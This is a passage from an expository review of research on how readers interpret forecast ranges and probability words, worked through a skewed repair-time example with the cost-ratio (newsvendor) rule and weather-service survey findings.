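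The students with the best mathematics scores made smaller errors overall. Nearly half of them gave answers that fitted a normal curve for the 60 and 75 percent intervals, but more than half gave answers that fitted a flat distribution for the 90 and 95 percent intervals. Rinne and Mazzocco think that scaling in proportion is a mathematical-looking method that numerate people use when their intuition fails. Dieckmann and colleagues found that numerate people tend to see a normal shape, but this may not hold for wide intervals.

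The counts are rough because each classification depends on three quick answers, and often two shapes fitted almost equally well. The drop in accuracy for wide intervals is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the classification. Rinne and Mazzocco suggest that 75 percent would be a better standard coverage than 90 or 95 percent for general readers.

This is a reason for two-band forecasts to print the likely band's coverage as well as its ends. A reader who sees only the 80 percent outer range for the repair, and assumes that probability is proportional to width, would give the stretch from 7.0 to 20.6 weeks a 37 percent chance. Marking that stretch as the likely band and labelling it "50 percent" corrects the error.

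The experiment can't show whether any students inferred a skewed shape. Each question asked about a range centred on the average, so a student who imagined a long tail of very wet years had no way to express it. The average was also in the middle of every interval, so students had no reason to imagine such a tail.

### Readers who believe the top figure

Some readers take one end of the range as the true answer instead of picturing a distribution. The best evidence comes from research on environmental health risks, where people have reasons to distrust the source.

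For *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment* (1994), Johnson and Slovic wrote mock news stories about "butydin", an imaginary chemical in a town's drinking water. Some stories gave a single figure for the added risk of cancer, either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. In others, they added that the true risk could be as low as zero or as high as ten times the figure. They recruited 180 people through a university newspaper in Oregon, and each read one story.

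Many readers were wrong about whether the story gave a single number or a range. Of those who had noticed a risk figure, 48 percent of the people given a single number said the story contained a range, and 20 percent of the people given a range said it contained a single number. Among the 92 readers who got this right, those who saw a range were more likely to rate the risk as high (34 percent against 14 percent) and to be worried (73 percent against 58 percent). Johnson and Slovic thought the readers who saw a range might have given more weight to its upper end.

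Later surveys included more direct questions about this. Johnson and Slovic (2003), in *Public Response to Uncertainty in Environmental Risk Estimates*, reported that about half of their Oregon respondents said they would believe that the highest number in a range "is the correct one". But when respondents estimated the community's risk themselves, only 14 percent put it at or above the top of the official range. The Oregon samples were young and well educated. In New Jersey, people living near factories also gave estimates that leaned towards the top, although many more of them answered "don't know".

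The respondents judged the risk partly by what they assumed about the speaker. Half of those in Oregon agreed that the government makes announcements about the environment only when a risk is high. One member of an earlier discussion group had ignored the zero at the bottom of the range, reasoning that nobody would have reported a zero risk. This reasoning produces a high estimate from any range. It could make readers more cautious about a right-skewed forecast, but it would make them just as cautious about a symmetric one.

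Some evidence suggests that the lower figure adds little once people have seen the upper one. Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein (2021), in *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification*, told German students about childhood leukaemia cases linked to the magnetic fields of power lines. Some read that there could be 2,400 cases worldwide, others that there could be between 100 and 2,400. The researchers expected the lower number to reduce fear and perceived risk, but it changed none of the reactions they measured. The students given the range may have focused on 2,400, or they may have paid little attention to the numbers.

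The Oregon discussion groups also saw a story that gave a most likely risk of 1 in 1,000 in a range from zero to 1 in 100. On a linear scale, the best estimate lies a tenth of the way up that range, but the story's graphic put it halfway. Members of one group took this to mean that every value in the range was equally likely. When the researchers showed them a bell curve instead, most found it more useful because it gave the relative chances, though some found it confusing.

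Members also disagreed about where to place the 1 in 1,000 estimate. One wanted it close to zero, since it is much less than 1 in 100. Another wanted it next to 1 in 100, since both are a long way from zero. An ordinary scale supports the first view. A logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the risk, gives some support to the second, because zero is infinitely far away. A group that saw both versions thought placing the estimate higher made the risk seem higher. A logarithmic scale can thus make a skewed range look symmetric, and readers may take the visual middle of the chart as the middle of the forecast.

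### Fan charts, box plots and ranges

The largest recent comparison of charts is in a Bank of England working paper, *Anchors aweigh?*. McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) showed inflation forecasts for an imaginary economy to 300 people representative of the British public and to 75 experts, including central bank staff, financial journalists and doctoral students in economics. Each person saw five forecasts in different formats and could earn a bonus for correct answers.

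The fan chart had a central line with shaded bands for 70 and 90 percent coverage. The box plot had a box for 50 percent and "whiskers" for 99 percent. A plain range gave 99 percent limits, and a "speedometer" had a dial with the probabilities of several ranges printed beside it. The dot plot, in the style of the US Federal Reserve, had nine dots, each showing one forecaster's most likely outcome. The last format was a point forecast with no ranges.

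One question was about how likely inflation was to fall between two given values. Another tested whether people understood that outcomes were more likely the nearer they were to the central forecast.

| Format | Coverage shown | Public choosing the right probability | Public knowing that nearer outcomes are likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan chart | 70% and 90% | 50% | 68% |
| Speedometer | several printed ranges | 42% | 65% |
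| Box plot | 50% and 99% | 42% | 59% |
| Range | 99% | 17% | 60% |
| Dot plot of forecasters | none | under 1% | 60% |
| Point forecast | none | under 1% | 54% |

The bottom two formats scored near zero on probabilities because they didn't contain any. Nearly all the experts recognised the sensible answer, that the chart gave too little information, but more than three quarters of the public named a probability. Half the public thought a point forecast showed little uncertainty. The score for the plain range may be slightly harsh, because McMahon and colleagues regarded one of the other answers as understandable.

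Readers judged probabilities far more accurately from the fan chart and the box plot, which put a narrower interval inside a wider one, than from the single range. Even so, half the public misread the fan chart's probabilities, and about a third didn't recognise that it showed outcomes near the central line as more likely. The paper's estimates imply that about 80 percent of experts chose the right probability from the fan chart and about 87 percent understood that outcomes nearer the line were more likely. The format made no difference to how well readers identified the central forecast, which about 80 percent of the public and more than 95 percent of the experts got right.

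McMahon and colleagues concluded that fan charts were the best all-round choice, and used them in a second experiment on how people react when a forecast misses. That conclusion looks sound for symmetric forecasts but may not hold for skewed ones, because the researchers generated their inflation figures from symmetric random shocks. Someone who assumed that every forecast is symmetric could have answered all the questions correctly.

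Even the rule that outcomes nearer the mode are more likely can give wrong answers when a forecast is skewed. In the two-piece inflation forecast with a mode of 2 percent and spreads of 1 point below it and 2 points above, inflation of 3.5 percent is further from the mode than inflation of 1 percent, but its probability density is about a quarter higher. A member of the public who had learned to read the experiment's fan charts perfectly would get this comparison wrong.

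The fan chart's advantage over the box plot might also change. A box plot with a line at the median makes skew fairly easy to see, because the line is closer to one end of the box. In the experiment, the line marked the most likely outcome, which is also the median in a symmetric forecast. In the equal-tailed repair forecast, that outcome lies below the box, so a chart that marked it would need an explanation.

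### Counting dots

A quantile dotplot shows the whole distribution as a small number of dots, each standing for an equal share of probability. It looks like the Federal Reserve's dot plot, but its dots are possible outcomes rather than the opinions of different forecasters. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which 20 dots show a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, so each dot stands for a 5 percent chance. The reader finds the chance of frost by counting the dots at or below freezing and multiplying by five.

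To draw the repair forecast this way, the engineer would divide the distribution into 20 equal shares and put a dot at the middle percentile of each, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th. Stacked in columns five weeks wide, the dots would look like this:

| Weeks | Dots |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 3 |
| 5 to 10 | 5 |
| 10 to 15 | 4 |
| 15 to 20 | 3 |
| 20 to 25 | 1 |
| 25 to 30 | 1 |
| 30 to 35 | 1 |
| 35 to 40 | 1 |
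| 40 to 55 | 0 |
| 55 to 60 | 1 |

A manager can see the long tail in the dots without knowing what a lognormal distribution is. Ten of the 20 dots lie within the likely band, five below it and five above. Two lie beyond 33.5 weeks, at about 38 and 58 weeks. They represent the correct 10 percent of outcomes, whereas the normal curve fitted to the likely band put only 2.5 percent there. The tallest column contains the mode. A manager could misread the last dot, because it stands for the whole top 5 percent of outcomes, and some of those repairs would take much longer than 58 weeks.

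Experiments generally favour quantile dotplots. In the earlier tests that Padilla and colleagues reviewed, people who saw dotplots remembered distributions better and gave more consistent probability estimates than people who saw smooth probability curves. They also made better decisions about risks than people who saw intervals, smooth curves or a description in words. Two likely reasons are that people find "2 out of 20" easier to work with than "10 percent", and that the dots don't draw the eye to a single summary figure such as the mean.

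The review reports results for the format as a whole, without separating symmetric forecasts from skewed ones, and its own example is a normal curve. The case for using dotplots with skewed forecasts therefore depends partly on the arithmetic above. Counting dots gives the right probability for any shape, so readers have less need to guess the shape.

Readers also take into account how confident the forecaster is. Padilla and colleagues asked people to make decisions about aid using temperature forecasts drawn as dotplots, sometimes with a note on the forecaster's confidence. People became more cautious, as they should, when the dots were more spread out. They also became more cautious when the forecaster was less confident, even if the dots were the same. If a forecaster has already widened the distribution to allow for doubts about the model, adding a note about low confidence could lead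 readers to count the same doubts twice.

### Experiments with skewed or off-centre forecasts

Showing people the full shape of a distribution doesn't ensure that they use it. Awtrey, Thornley and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution neglect in performance evaluations*, reported five studies in which people judging performance often ignored variability and skew. In one, participants tried to explain why one group had more top achievers than another. A wider spread can produce that gap when the averages are equal, but participants overwhelmingly attributed it to a difference in averages, even with the complete distribution and its summary statistics in front of them. Judging people's achievements is quite different from reading a forecast, and explaining a gap is harder than counting dots, but the result suggests that readers who have seen a long tail may not allow for it.

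One large trial did use off-centre intervals. *How to communicate uncertainty?* (Lange, Minnich and Roggenkamp, 2021) reports a registered survey experiment with 1,505 people in Germany. Participants saw several days of real temperatures from an undisclosed place, then considered bets on the temperature nine days later. For each bet, they stated the chance of winning at which they would rather play a lottery with known odds. This figure, called a matching probability, reflects both how likely they thought the outcome was and how much they disliked not knowing the odds.

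The participants then received an expert's forecast and went through the bets again. Roughly a third saw a point forecast, a third an asymmetric interval and a third both. In each group, about half received a forecast in line with the earlier temperatures and half a surprising one.

*Ambiguity Attitudes and Surprises*, a 2023 working paper by the same researchers (Minnich, Roggenkamp and Lange), reports results from this design. Surprising news and the format of the forecast had little effect on people's general attitude to unknown odds. However, the format did change how people revised their beliefs, and with them the matching probabilities they gave to particular temperatures.

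This shows that an interval and a point forecast can lead people to different beliefs about the same event, but it doesn't show whether the asymmetry has an effect. No group received a symmetric interval, so the differences may come from giving people any interval. To isolate the effect of asymmetry, researchers would need to give two groups intervals of the same width and coverage, one centred on the point forecast and the other off-centre, and ask each group how likely a miss is in each direction.

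## What readers take "likely" and "most likely" to mean

Readers in those experiments interpreted numbers or pictures, but a two-band forecast usually also labels its inner band with a word. The word "likely" has two meanings, which can differ widely. On official scales, it means a high probability. When people talk about amounts in everyday conversation, they often use it for the typical values around the peak of the distribution, even if the outcome will probably fall outside that range.

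### Official scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defines "likely" as a probability of 66 to 100 percent and "very likely" as 90 to 100 percent (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, 2010). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines both "likely" and "probable" as 55 to 80 percent (*Analytic Standards*, 2015). An event with a 60 percent chance is therefore "likely" to an intelligence analyst but not to a climate scientist. A likely band with 50 percent coverage, such as the engineer's, meets neither definition.

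In *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, Teigen (2022) objects that organisations rarely check whether readers understand scales that assign percentages to phrases like "likely" as intended. He adds that these scales seem to assume only two possible outcomes. NATO's scale, for example, defines an "even chance" as 40 to 60 percent, but in a raffle where 100 people hold one ticket each, everyone has an even chance of winning, and that chance is 1 percent.

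Amounts have many possible outcomes too, but a forecaster can name an interval and ask the yes-or-no question of whether the outcome will fall inside it. Mastrandrea and colleagues explicitly allow this, and by their definition "a rise of 26 to 55 cm is likely" means that the interval has a coverage of at least about two thirds. The official meaning therefore works for a likely band if readers know it, but like any stated coverage, it doesn't specify how much of the remaining probability lies on each side. They also encourage authors to describe the tails, and to replace the word with probabilities or a full distribution when they have enough information.

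### The likely cost of a road

*What is a "likely" amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) reports six studies of the everyday meaning of "likely", with 2,228 participants. The first used a real Norwegian road project, with the costs converted to pounds. Participants saw a bell curve of possible costs with the 15th, 50th (£110 million) and 85th percentiles marked. Some wrote the range of costs they thought experts would call "likely", and others the range they thought experts would call "most likely". They then estimated the probability the experts would give to that range.

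Under the official meaning, a likely range should hold well over half the probability, while a most likely range could be a narrow band around the peak. The participants made almost no distinction between the two, giving likely ranges that averaged £44.8 million wide and most likely ranges that averaged £45.2 million. The experts' own 70 percent range was £70 million wide. Both of the participants' average ranges would hold about half the probability on a normal curve fitted to the experts' percentiles. The participants thought the experts would assign a probability of 62 percent to the likely range and 66 percent to the most likely one.

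The narrow ranges are weak evidence by themselves, because £110 million was the only figure on the graph and participants had to guess the scale. Teigen and colleagues fixed this in their second study with a bar chart that had costs marked along the bottom. The tallest bar covered costs of £100 to £110 million and had a probability of 15 percent. A third of the people asked for a "most likely" range chose that bar alone, as did a fifth of those asked for a "likely" range. On average, they gave it about the same probability as other people gave the five middle bars, which together had a probability of about 65 percent.

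Printing the percentages above the bars helped little. In the third study, 43 people chose the middle bar as the likely range, but only ten of them gave it the printed probability of 15 or 16 percent, and most gave it more than 50 percent. People distinguished "likely" from "most likely" somewhat better when they had to define both. In that version, 59 percent made the likely range wider than the most likely one, but 20 percent did the opposite.

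The fourth study reversed the task. Participants saw the unlabelled bars again, and the researchers named four segments of the distribution. One group called each segment "likely" or "not likely", and another estimated its probability.

| Cost of the road | Actual probability | People calling it "likely" | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under £80 million | 17% | 24% | 31% |
| £90 to £120 million | 42% | 95% | 57% |
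| £100 to £110 million | 15% | 88% | 55% |
| Over £130 million | 18% | 28% | 37% |

The narrow central segment was slightly less probable than either tail, yet people were at least three times as willing to call it likely. Each of the four segments had less than a 50% chance, but nobody called all four "not likely".

People didn't always favour the central bar so strongly. In a follow-up with 72 Norwegian psychology students, 75 percent called the central bar "probable", and 72 percent said the same of costs above £120 million, which had a 29 percent chance. Only 44 percent said it of an equally large lower tail. Teigen and colleagues suggest that the students expected public projects to overrun. In a fifth study, about sea levels and Covid infections, people agreed more strongly that a central bar was likely than that much larger tails were, but their average ratings for the tails were at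 or slightly above the midpoint of the agreement scale.

### An exam with a lopsided chart

All these distributions were symmetric, so nobody could tell whether participants applied "likely" to the most frequent value or the middle one. The sixth study separated the two, using 477 participants recruited to match the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. About half saw a bar chart of 100 students' scores on an eight-question exam. Most students had done well and a few had done badly, so the long tail was towards low scores, the opposite of the repair forecast. The mode was 7 and the median was 6.

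Participants then decided whether "likely" or "not likely" better described a student getting 7, 6, or less than 5. The other half saw the same bars relabelled to show how many of the 100 questions in a test bank were about each of eight countries. They judged which country would come up.

| Outcome | Actual share | "Likely", as exam scores | "Likely", as countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 7, or the UK | 25% | 65% | 89% |
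| Score of 6, or Russia | 20% | 72% | 79% |
| Score of 1 to 4, or four other countries | 25% | 20% | 40% |

Most people therefore called a 25 percent chance "likely" when it belonged to the tallest bar and "not likely" when it was spread along the tail. The median did as well as the mode, and 62 percent of people called both likely. The two thirds of participants who answered all three of the researchers' questions about the chart correctly chose "likely" about as often as the others did, so misreading the chart doesn't explain the result.

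The study didn't ask about scores of 5 and 8, which held the remaining 30 percent and would have been the most useful for understanding what people mean by a likely band. An 8 is next to the mode on the short side, and a 5 is next to the median on the long side. Without those answers, the study can't show how far people extend "likely" in each direction, or whether the band they have in mind is closer to an equal-tailed band or to the shortest one.

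The study also didn't collect numerical probabilities. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023) collected them in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, using two skewed charts and 84 participants. One chart showed how long 150 laptop batteries had lasted, with a long tail towards short lives. The other showed how much 200 pairs of jeans had shrunk, with a long tail towards heavy shrinkage. Participants completed a prediction by choosing an amount and a word such as "likely", "expected" or "possible" from lists, then estimated the probability of that amount.

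| | Batteries | Jeans |
|---|---|---|
| Mode, and its share of cases | 3 hours, 27% | 0.8 cm, 25% |
| Median, and its share of cases | 2.5 hours, 23% | 1 cm, 20% |
| People choosing the mode | 70% | 63% |
| People choosing the median | 16% | 12% |
| Average probability given to the chosen amount | 63% | 59% |

"Likely" and "most likely" were among the most popular words for both. The mode did much better against the median here than in the exam study, probably because each person could choose only one amount. The probabilities were more than twice what the charts supported. If people treat the repair forecast the same way, a manager who reads "about 6 weeks is most likely" could think 6 weeks has a better than even chance, when the repair will probably take longer.

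Juanchich and colleagues asked 91 people to interpret the statement that a battery would likely last 2.5 hours. Seventy percent took it to mean about 2.5 hours. Only 21 percent took it to mean at least 2.5 hours, a reading that would justify giving the statement a higher probability.

In another experiment, participants chose a range instead of a single amount. Those who chose only the tallest bar overestimated its probability by about 40 percentage points. When the researchers instead asked them how many of the tested batteries or jeans fell in that range, their average answer was within about 1 point of the correct figure. They could evidently read the chart but didn't treat the share of past cases as the probability for the next one. A forecaster could therefore write "about 10 of 20 similar repairs take between 7 and 21 weeks" next to the word "likely".

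Most participants in these studies came from online panels and judged imaginary cases with nothing at stake. The choice between "likely" and "not likely" may also have inflated some of the results, since "not likely" is an odd description of the tallest bar on a chart. But the habit also appeared when people chose their own words. In a pilot experiment by Juanchich and colleagues, 114 people supplied both the word and the amount. They mostly chose the middle amount and used "likely" more than any other word. On average, they gave their chosen amounts a probability of 64 percent, while the charts supported about 30 percent. The researchers discarded more than a quarter of the sentences as nonsensical, so these figures are rough. Across the studies by Teigen and colleagues, more educated participants did not consistently do better. It is less clear how the habit would affect a manager who has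 worked with the same forecaster for years and has seen how often the costs called "likely" turn out to be right.

### Norway's "most likely" road costs

Norwegian rules require estimators to calculate a full probability distribution for the cost of large public investments. According to Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, reports often call the 15th percentile of this distribution the "minimum", the 50th the "most likely" cost and the 85th the "maximum". For the road in their first study, these were 750, 1,100 and 1,450 million kroner. The distribution was symmetric, so the median was also the mode and "most likely" was accurate. The other two labels are wrong for a distribution of any shape, because 30 percent of outcomes fall below the "minimum" or above the "maximum".

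When the distribution is skewed, it is also wrong to label the median "most likely". Suppose a tunnel's cost has a lognormal distribution with a median of 1,000 million kroner and a log standard deviation of 0.4. The report would give a minimum of 661 million, a most likely cost of 1,000 million and a maximum of 1,514 million. The most likely cost is actually 852 million. Some reports call the median the "expected" cost instead, but that term fits the mean, 1,083 million.

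The number itself can still be sound. *Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates*, an analysis of 69 large Norwegian government projects, found that the medians were fairly accurate and unbiased, though it criticised imprecision about what a "cost estimate" means. The label does harm when someone takes it literally. An estimator asked for the tunnel's "most likely" cost could reasonably answer 852 million. A ministry used to reading "most likely" as the median would then set a budget it thinks has an even chance of being enough, when the tunnel has a 66 percent chance of costing more.

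### "Can", "possible" and the top of the range

Forecasters often describe the outer range with words such as "can" and "possible". In *Entirely possible overruns*, Teigen, Andersen and colleagues (2019) gave a probability distribution for a highway's cost to students, judges and employees of a large construction company. All three groups regularly used "can", "entirely possible" and "not surprising" for improbable costs at or near the top of the distribution. This is some evidence that educated professionals, including people in construction, also choose such words based on where an amount falls in the range.

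Juanchich and colleagues (2023) describe similar results from earlier experiments. When batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people tended to say that 3.5 hours was "possible" and that 4 hours, longer than any battery had lasted, was "unlikely". The value people choose also depends on the listener. They gave the highest price as the possible one when talking to someone who wanted to let a flat, and the lowest when talking to someone looking for a flat.

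People who hear only the word "possible" tend to take it to mean a probability of about 50 percent. In one climate study, people chose a sea-level rise of 45 cm, which had a 10 percent chance, as an example of what was possible, and then put its probability at 50 percent. In a survey reported in an older CIA article, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant as numbers, but not on what "possible" meant.

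Suppose the engineer says that the repair "can take 33 weeks", which is close to the top of the 80 percent outer range. A manager who takes this as the longest possible repair will have no plan for the one repair in ten that takes longer. A manager who takes it to mean an even chance of 33 weeks will pay for far too much cover. The engineer can avoid both mistakes by saying that one repair in ten takes longer than 33 weeks.

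### Why a wide range sounds unsure

A forecaster can raise the chance of being right by widening the range, but readers may not see the wider range as more likely to be right. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals are more likely*, ran five experiments with 923 students and online workers in Norway, the UK and the US. Participants compared forecasts from different teams of climate scientists. One team might predict warming of 1.1 to 6.4°C and another 2.2 to 5.4°C. The wider range contains the narrower one, so it is at least as likely to be correct.

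Most participants said that the narrow range conveyed more certainty. When asked which forecast was more likely or more certain to be correct, more participants chose the wide range, but still only about 40 percent, and about 25 percent chose the narrow one. In one experiment, participants also rated the team with the narrow range as somewhat more expert.

Stating a range's probability seems to help. Løhre and colleagues cite another study in which most people judged a wide range with a 90 percent probability to be more certain than a narrow one with a 50 percent probability. They suggest giving readers a narrow range and a wide one together, as a two-band forecast does. They didn't test this, and they warn that it makes the message more complex.

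The preference for narrow ranges is a particular problem when a forecast is skewed, because the engineer can look more certain without changing any beliefs. Switching the repair's 80 percent range from equal-tailed to shortest makes it about 7 weeks narrower but nearly doubles the chance that the repair will take longer than the top of the range.

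## Which amount officials prepare for

Even a manager who reads a forecast correctly has to commit to one amount when ordering road salt or hiring a replacement machine. That choice depends on both the forecast and how much worse it is to prepare for too little than for too much.

### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose the manager has to choose in advance how long to hire the replacement machine. Each week of hire after the repair wastes $1,000. Each week without a machine costs the factory $3,000 more than hiring one would have. Hiring for too short a time therefore costs k = 3 times as much per week as hiring for too long.

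Let F(q) be the chance that the repair takes q weeks or less. If the manager has already hired for q weeks and considers adding a little more time, then for each dollar at risk of being wasted:

- the expected waste is F(q), the chance that the repair will already be finished
- the expected saving is k × (1 − F(q)), because each extra hour saves k times its cost if the repair is still going on

Extending the hire is worthwhile as long as the saving exceeds the waste. The best hire length, q, is where the two are equal, F(q) = k × (1 − F(q)), which gives F(q) = k / (k + 1). For k = 3, that is the 75th percentile, or 20.6 weeks, which is the top of the equal-tailed likely band.

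Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. Brokesova, Deck and Peliova (2022), in *Pull-to-center is not just for newsvendors*, credit the solution to a 1951 paper by Arrow, Harris and Marschak. *Post-Experiment Decisions* (2026) calls the percentile the "critical ratio" and writes it as the shortage cost divided by the sum of the shortage and excess costs, which is the same thing.

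The table gives the average cost of six plans, in thousands of dollars. A spare week always costs $1,000, and the cost of a missing week varies by column.

| Weeks hired | Missing week costs $333 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 (mode) | 4.0 | 11.1 | 32.3 | 96.1 |
| 7.0 (bottom of likely band) | 4.0 | 10.7 | 30.9 | 91.7 |
| 12 (median) | 4.8 | 9.5 | 23.6 | 65.7 |
| 18.9 (midpoint of outer range) | 8.2 | 11.1 | 19.9 | 46.3 |
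| 20.6 (top of likely band) | 9.3 | 11.9 | 19.8 | 43.5 |
| 33.5 (top of outer range) | 19.4 | 20.6 | 24.4 | 35.5 |

With k = 3, a manager who plans for the "most likely" repair time pays 63 percent more on average than one who follows the rule. A manager who knows nothing about cost ratios and plans for the midpoint of the outer range pays only about $100 more than the minimum. The midpoint does well here by luck, because the long upper tail raises it to the 71st percentile, close to the rule's 75th. Planning for the midpoint costs 30 percent more than the best plan when a missing week costs $9,000, and more than twice as much when it costs $333. In a symmetric forecast the midpoint is the median, which is the best plan only if the two kinds of error cost the same.

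The manager doesn't need to know the cost ratio precisely. A manager who believes it is 2 when it is really 3 would hire for 16.9 weeks and pay only about 3 percent more than the minimum.

A two-band forecast with equal tails is convenient because its ends are the best plans for particular values of the cost ratio k. The top of a 50 percent band suits k = 3 and the top of an 80 percent range suits k = 9, while the lower ends suit k = 1/3 and k = 1/9. Shortest bands don't have this property. If the engineer's likely band is the shortest one and the manager mistakes its top, 13.1 weeks, for the 75th percentile, the average cost with k = 3 rises from $19,800 to $22,600.

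The rule applies when every missing week costs the same and the manager wants the lowest average cost. The manager has reason to hire for longer if the factory would lose its main customer after 25 weeks or couldn't survive one very large loss, and to start with a shorter hire if it can be extended later at the same price.

Some decisions are yes or no, such as whether to close a school. If acting costs C and prevents a loss of L, it pays on average to act whenever the chance of the event is greater than C / L. Roulston, Bolton and colleagues based an experiment on this rule in *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, using the example of a company that salts roads. If salting costs 1,000 tokens and leaving an icy road unsalted costs 10,000, the company should salt whenever the chance of frost is above 10 percent. The trade-off is the same as in the repair,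 with k equal to 9, because salting needlessly wastes 1,000 tokens and failing to salt an icy road costs an extra 9,000.

### What officials say they would prepare for

The National Weather Service encourages users to look beyond the official forecast. Slides from its Fort Worth office (Gordon, in *Probabilistic Forecasts & Messaging*) describe the high-end amount, which has a 10 percent chance of occurring, as "a reasonable worst case to prepare for". The office issues it mainly for emergency managers. By the cost-ratio rule, the 90th percentile is the right amount for someone whose shortages cost nine times as much as excess preparation. A National Weather Service fact sheet notes that a forecast of 6 to 10 inches can still leave a reasonable chance of 12, and suggests having extra batteries, flashlights and food. Those cost little and keep for the next storm, so buying them is easier to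 justify than closing every school in a county for the same 12 inches.

In 2022 the National Weather Service asked its partners how they would use probabilistic winter forecasts. *NWS Partners' Preferences, Perceptions, and Uses of Probabilistic Winter Forecast Information* (Rogers, Serr and colleagues, 2023) reports answers from 2,503 people in the central United States who receive the agency's forecasts for their work. Of these, 37 percent were emergency managers, 22 percent school officials and 10 percent transportation officials. The rest included journalists, health officials and police. Respondents had an average of 16 years' experience.

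One question asked respondents what amount they would prepare for if the forecast were 2 to 8 inches of snow. Fifty-eight percent chose the midpoint of 5 inches, 31 percent the top and 7 percent the bottom. School officials were the least likely to choose the top, at 16 percent compared with 33 to 37 percent in the other groups. Seventy percent of school officials chose the midpoint and 12 percent the bottom.

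The survey later showed a map with a forecast of 3 to 10 inches for Marshalltown, Iowa, and asked the same question.

| | Would prepare for 6 to 7 inches | Would prepare for 10 inches |
|---|---|---|
| School officials | 74% | 11% |
| Emergency managers | 59% | 33% |
| Transportation officials | 54% | 35% |
| Others | 61% | 28% |

The range on the map ran from the 25th percentile to the 75th. An official who prepared for "the high end" had a 1 in 4 chance of getting more snow than that, so the high end was far from a worst case. How much more snow could fall depends on the shape of the distribution. If it were lognormal, the median would be 5.5 inches and one storm in ten would bring more than 17. The midpoint of the range would then be the 58th percentile, the best choice for an official whose shortages cost about 1.4 times as much as excess preparation. The 2 to 8 inch question didn't give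 the chance that snowfall would land within the range, so nobody can work out what cost ratio those answers imply.

Despite the wide range, between 55 and 66 percent of each group called the Marshalltown forecast very or extremely useful, and 82 percent of all respondents said they would be very or extremely likely to prepare for the storm. Among those at least somewhat likely to prepare, 57 percent found the upper end of the ranges helpful, but only 30 percent found the lower end helpful. Transportation officials were more interested in the lower end than other respondents were. Rogers and colleagues note elsewhere in their report that these officials often have to treat roads for any amount of snow.

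In every group, most officials (64 to 81 percent) also said that the miss that would cause them the most trouble was a forecast of 3 to 5 inches followed by 10 or more. Among school officials, however, 23 percent picked a forecast of 6 to 10 inches followed by 3 or less, a larger share than in the other groups. Rogers and colleagues suggest that schools that close unnecessarily get complaints from parents. The pattern fits the cost-ratio rule, since the group with the most to lose from over-preparing was also the least likely to prepare for the top of the range.

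The survey doesn't establish that the majority who chose the midpoint were making a mistake. At least a fifth of emergency managers must have both chosen the midpoint for Marshalltown and named the under-forecast as the worst miss, but the two misses differed in size. In the under-forecast, snowfall was at least 5 inches above the top of the forecast range, while in the over-forecast it was at least 3 inches below the bottom. The survey had no question about how much harm an inch too many or too few would do, and the rule can't be applied without that figure. "Preparing for 5 inches" can also mean different things to someone deciding how much salt to order and someone deciding whether to open a shelter.

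For yes-or-no decisions, officials in the survey said how certain forecasters would have to be of a high-impact storm before they started to act. On average, officials wanted more than 80 percent certainty when the storm was less than a day away, but only about 10 percent when it was more than three days away. Taken literally, an 80 percent threshold makes sense only if the action costs 80 percent of the loss it prevents. That is plausible for cancelling a school day but less so for moving supplies into place, although emergency managers wanted only slightly less certainty before moving supplies.

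The pattern may arise because early steps are cheap and easy to reverse, while late ones are expensive. Or officials may have been describing the certainty forecasters usually give them at each stage, rather than the minimum they would need to act. Both explanations fit the answers.

The rule also requires officials to work out probabilities for amounts that the forecast doesn't print, and many found this hard. A pair of maps showed a 48 percent chance of more than 2 inches in Vermillion, South Dakota, and a 4 percent chance of more than 4. The chance of 1 inch has to be higher than 48 percent, because any storm that brings 2 inches also brings 1, but slightly less than half of survey respondents said so. Another 28 percent thought it was exactly 48 percent, and 18 percent thought it was lower. But 91 percent could pick out the town with the highest chance of more than 2 inches, which they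 could read directly off the map. Forecasters who know which percentile or threshold their users need would do better to print it.

### A narrow range with both ends

The survey also asked officials, in two steps, which format they preferred. The first step described the chances only in words. Fifty-five percent preferred a range of 3 to 7 inches with a "medium" chance of being right, 30 percent preferred 2 to 8 inches with a "high" chance, and 16 percent preferred 4 to 6 inches with a "low" chance.

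The second question replaced the words with percentages and added a fourth option, a narrow range with a low-end and a high-end amount. Forecasters sometimes call those outer amounts "goalposts".

| Format | Share preferring it |
|---|---|
| 80% chance of 2 to 8 inches | 39% |
| 4 to 6 inches, with a possible low end of 2 and high end of 8 | 36% |
| 50% chance of 3 to 7 inches | 22% |
| 30% chance of 4 to 6 inches | 3% |

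Support for the middle range fell sharply once people learned that "medium" meant 50 percent. Rogers and colleagues think many had imagined a higher figure. The narrow range was unpopular when labeled 30 percent, but it was among the most popular options when shown with goalposts and no percentage. Of those who had originally wanted the narrow range, 58 percent chose the goalposts version.

Part of its appeal may therefore be that it looks precise. A reader sees 4 to 6 inches first and isn't told that the snow will probably fall outside that range. But when the survey asked officials whether they preferred ranges with or without percentages, 77 percent wanted the percentages and 7 percent didn't. That question left out the goalposts version, so it is unclear how many would have liked goalposts with percentages.

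This is the closest the survey came to a two-band forecast, and it shows only that many officials like the format. The survey had no question about what amount they would prepare for on seeing one. The example was also symmetric, with both ranges centred on 5 inches, so anyone who took the midpoint got the same amount from either range.

When a forecast is skewed, the likely band and the outer range have different midpoints. For the repair, these are 13.8 and 18.9 weeks, respectively. If officials habitually prepare for "the middle", how much they prepare could depend on which range they look at first. For light snowfall, the low end may be zero, in which case greater uncertainty can widen the range only upward.

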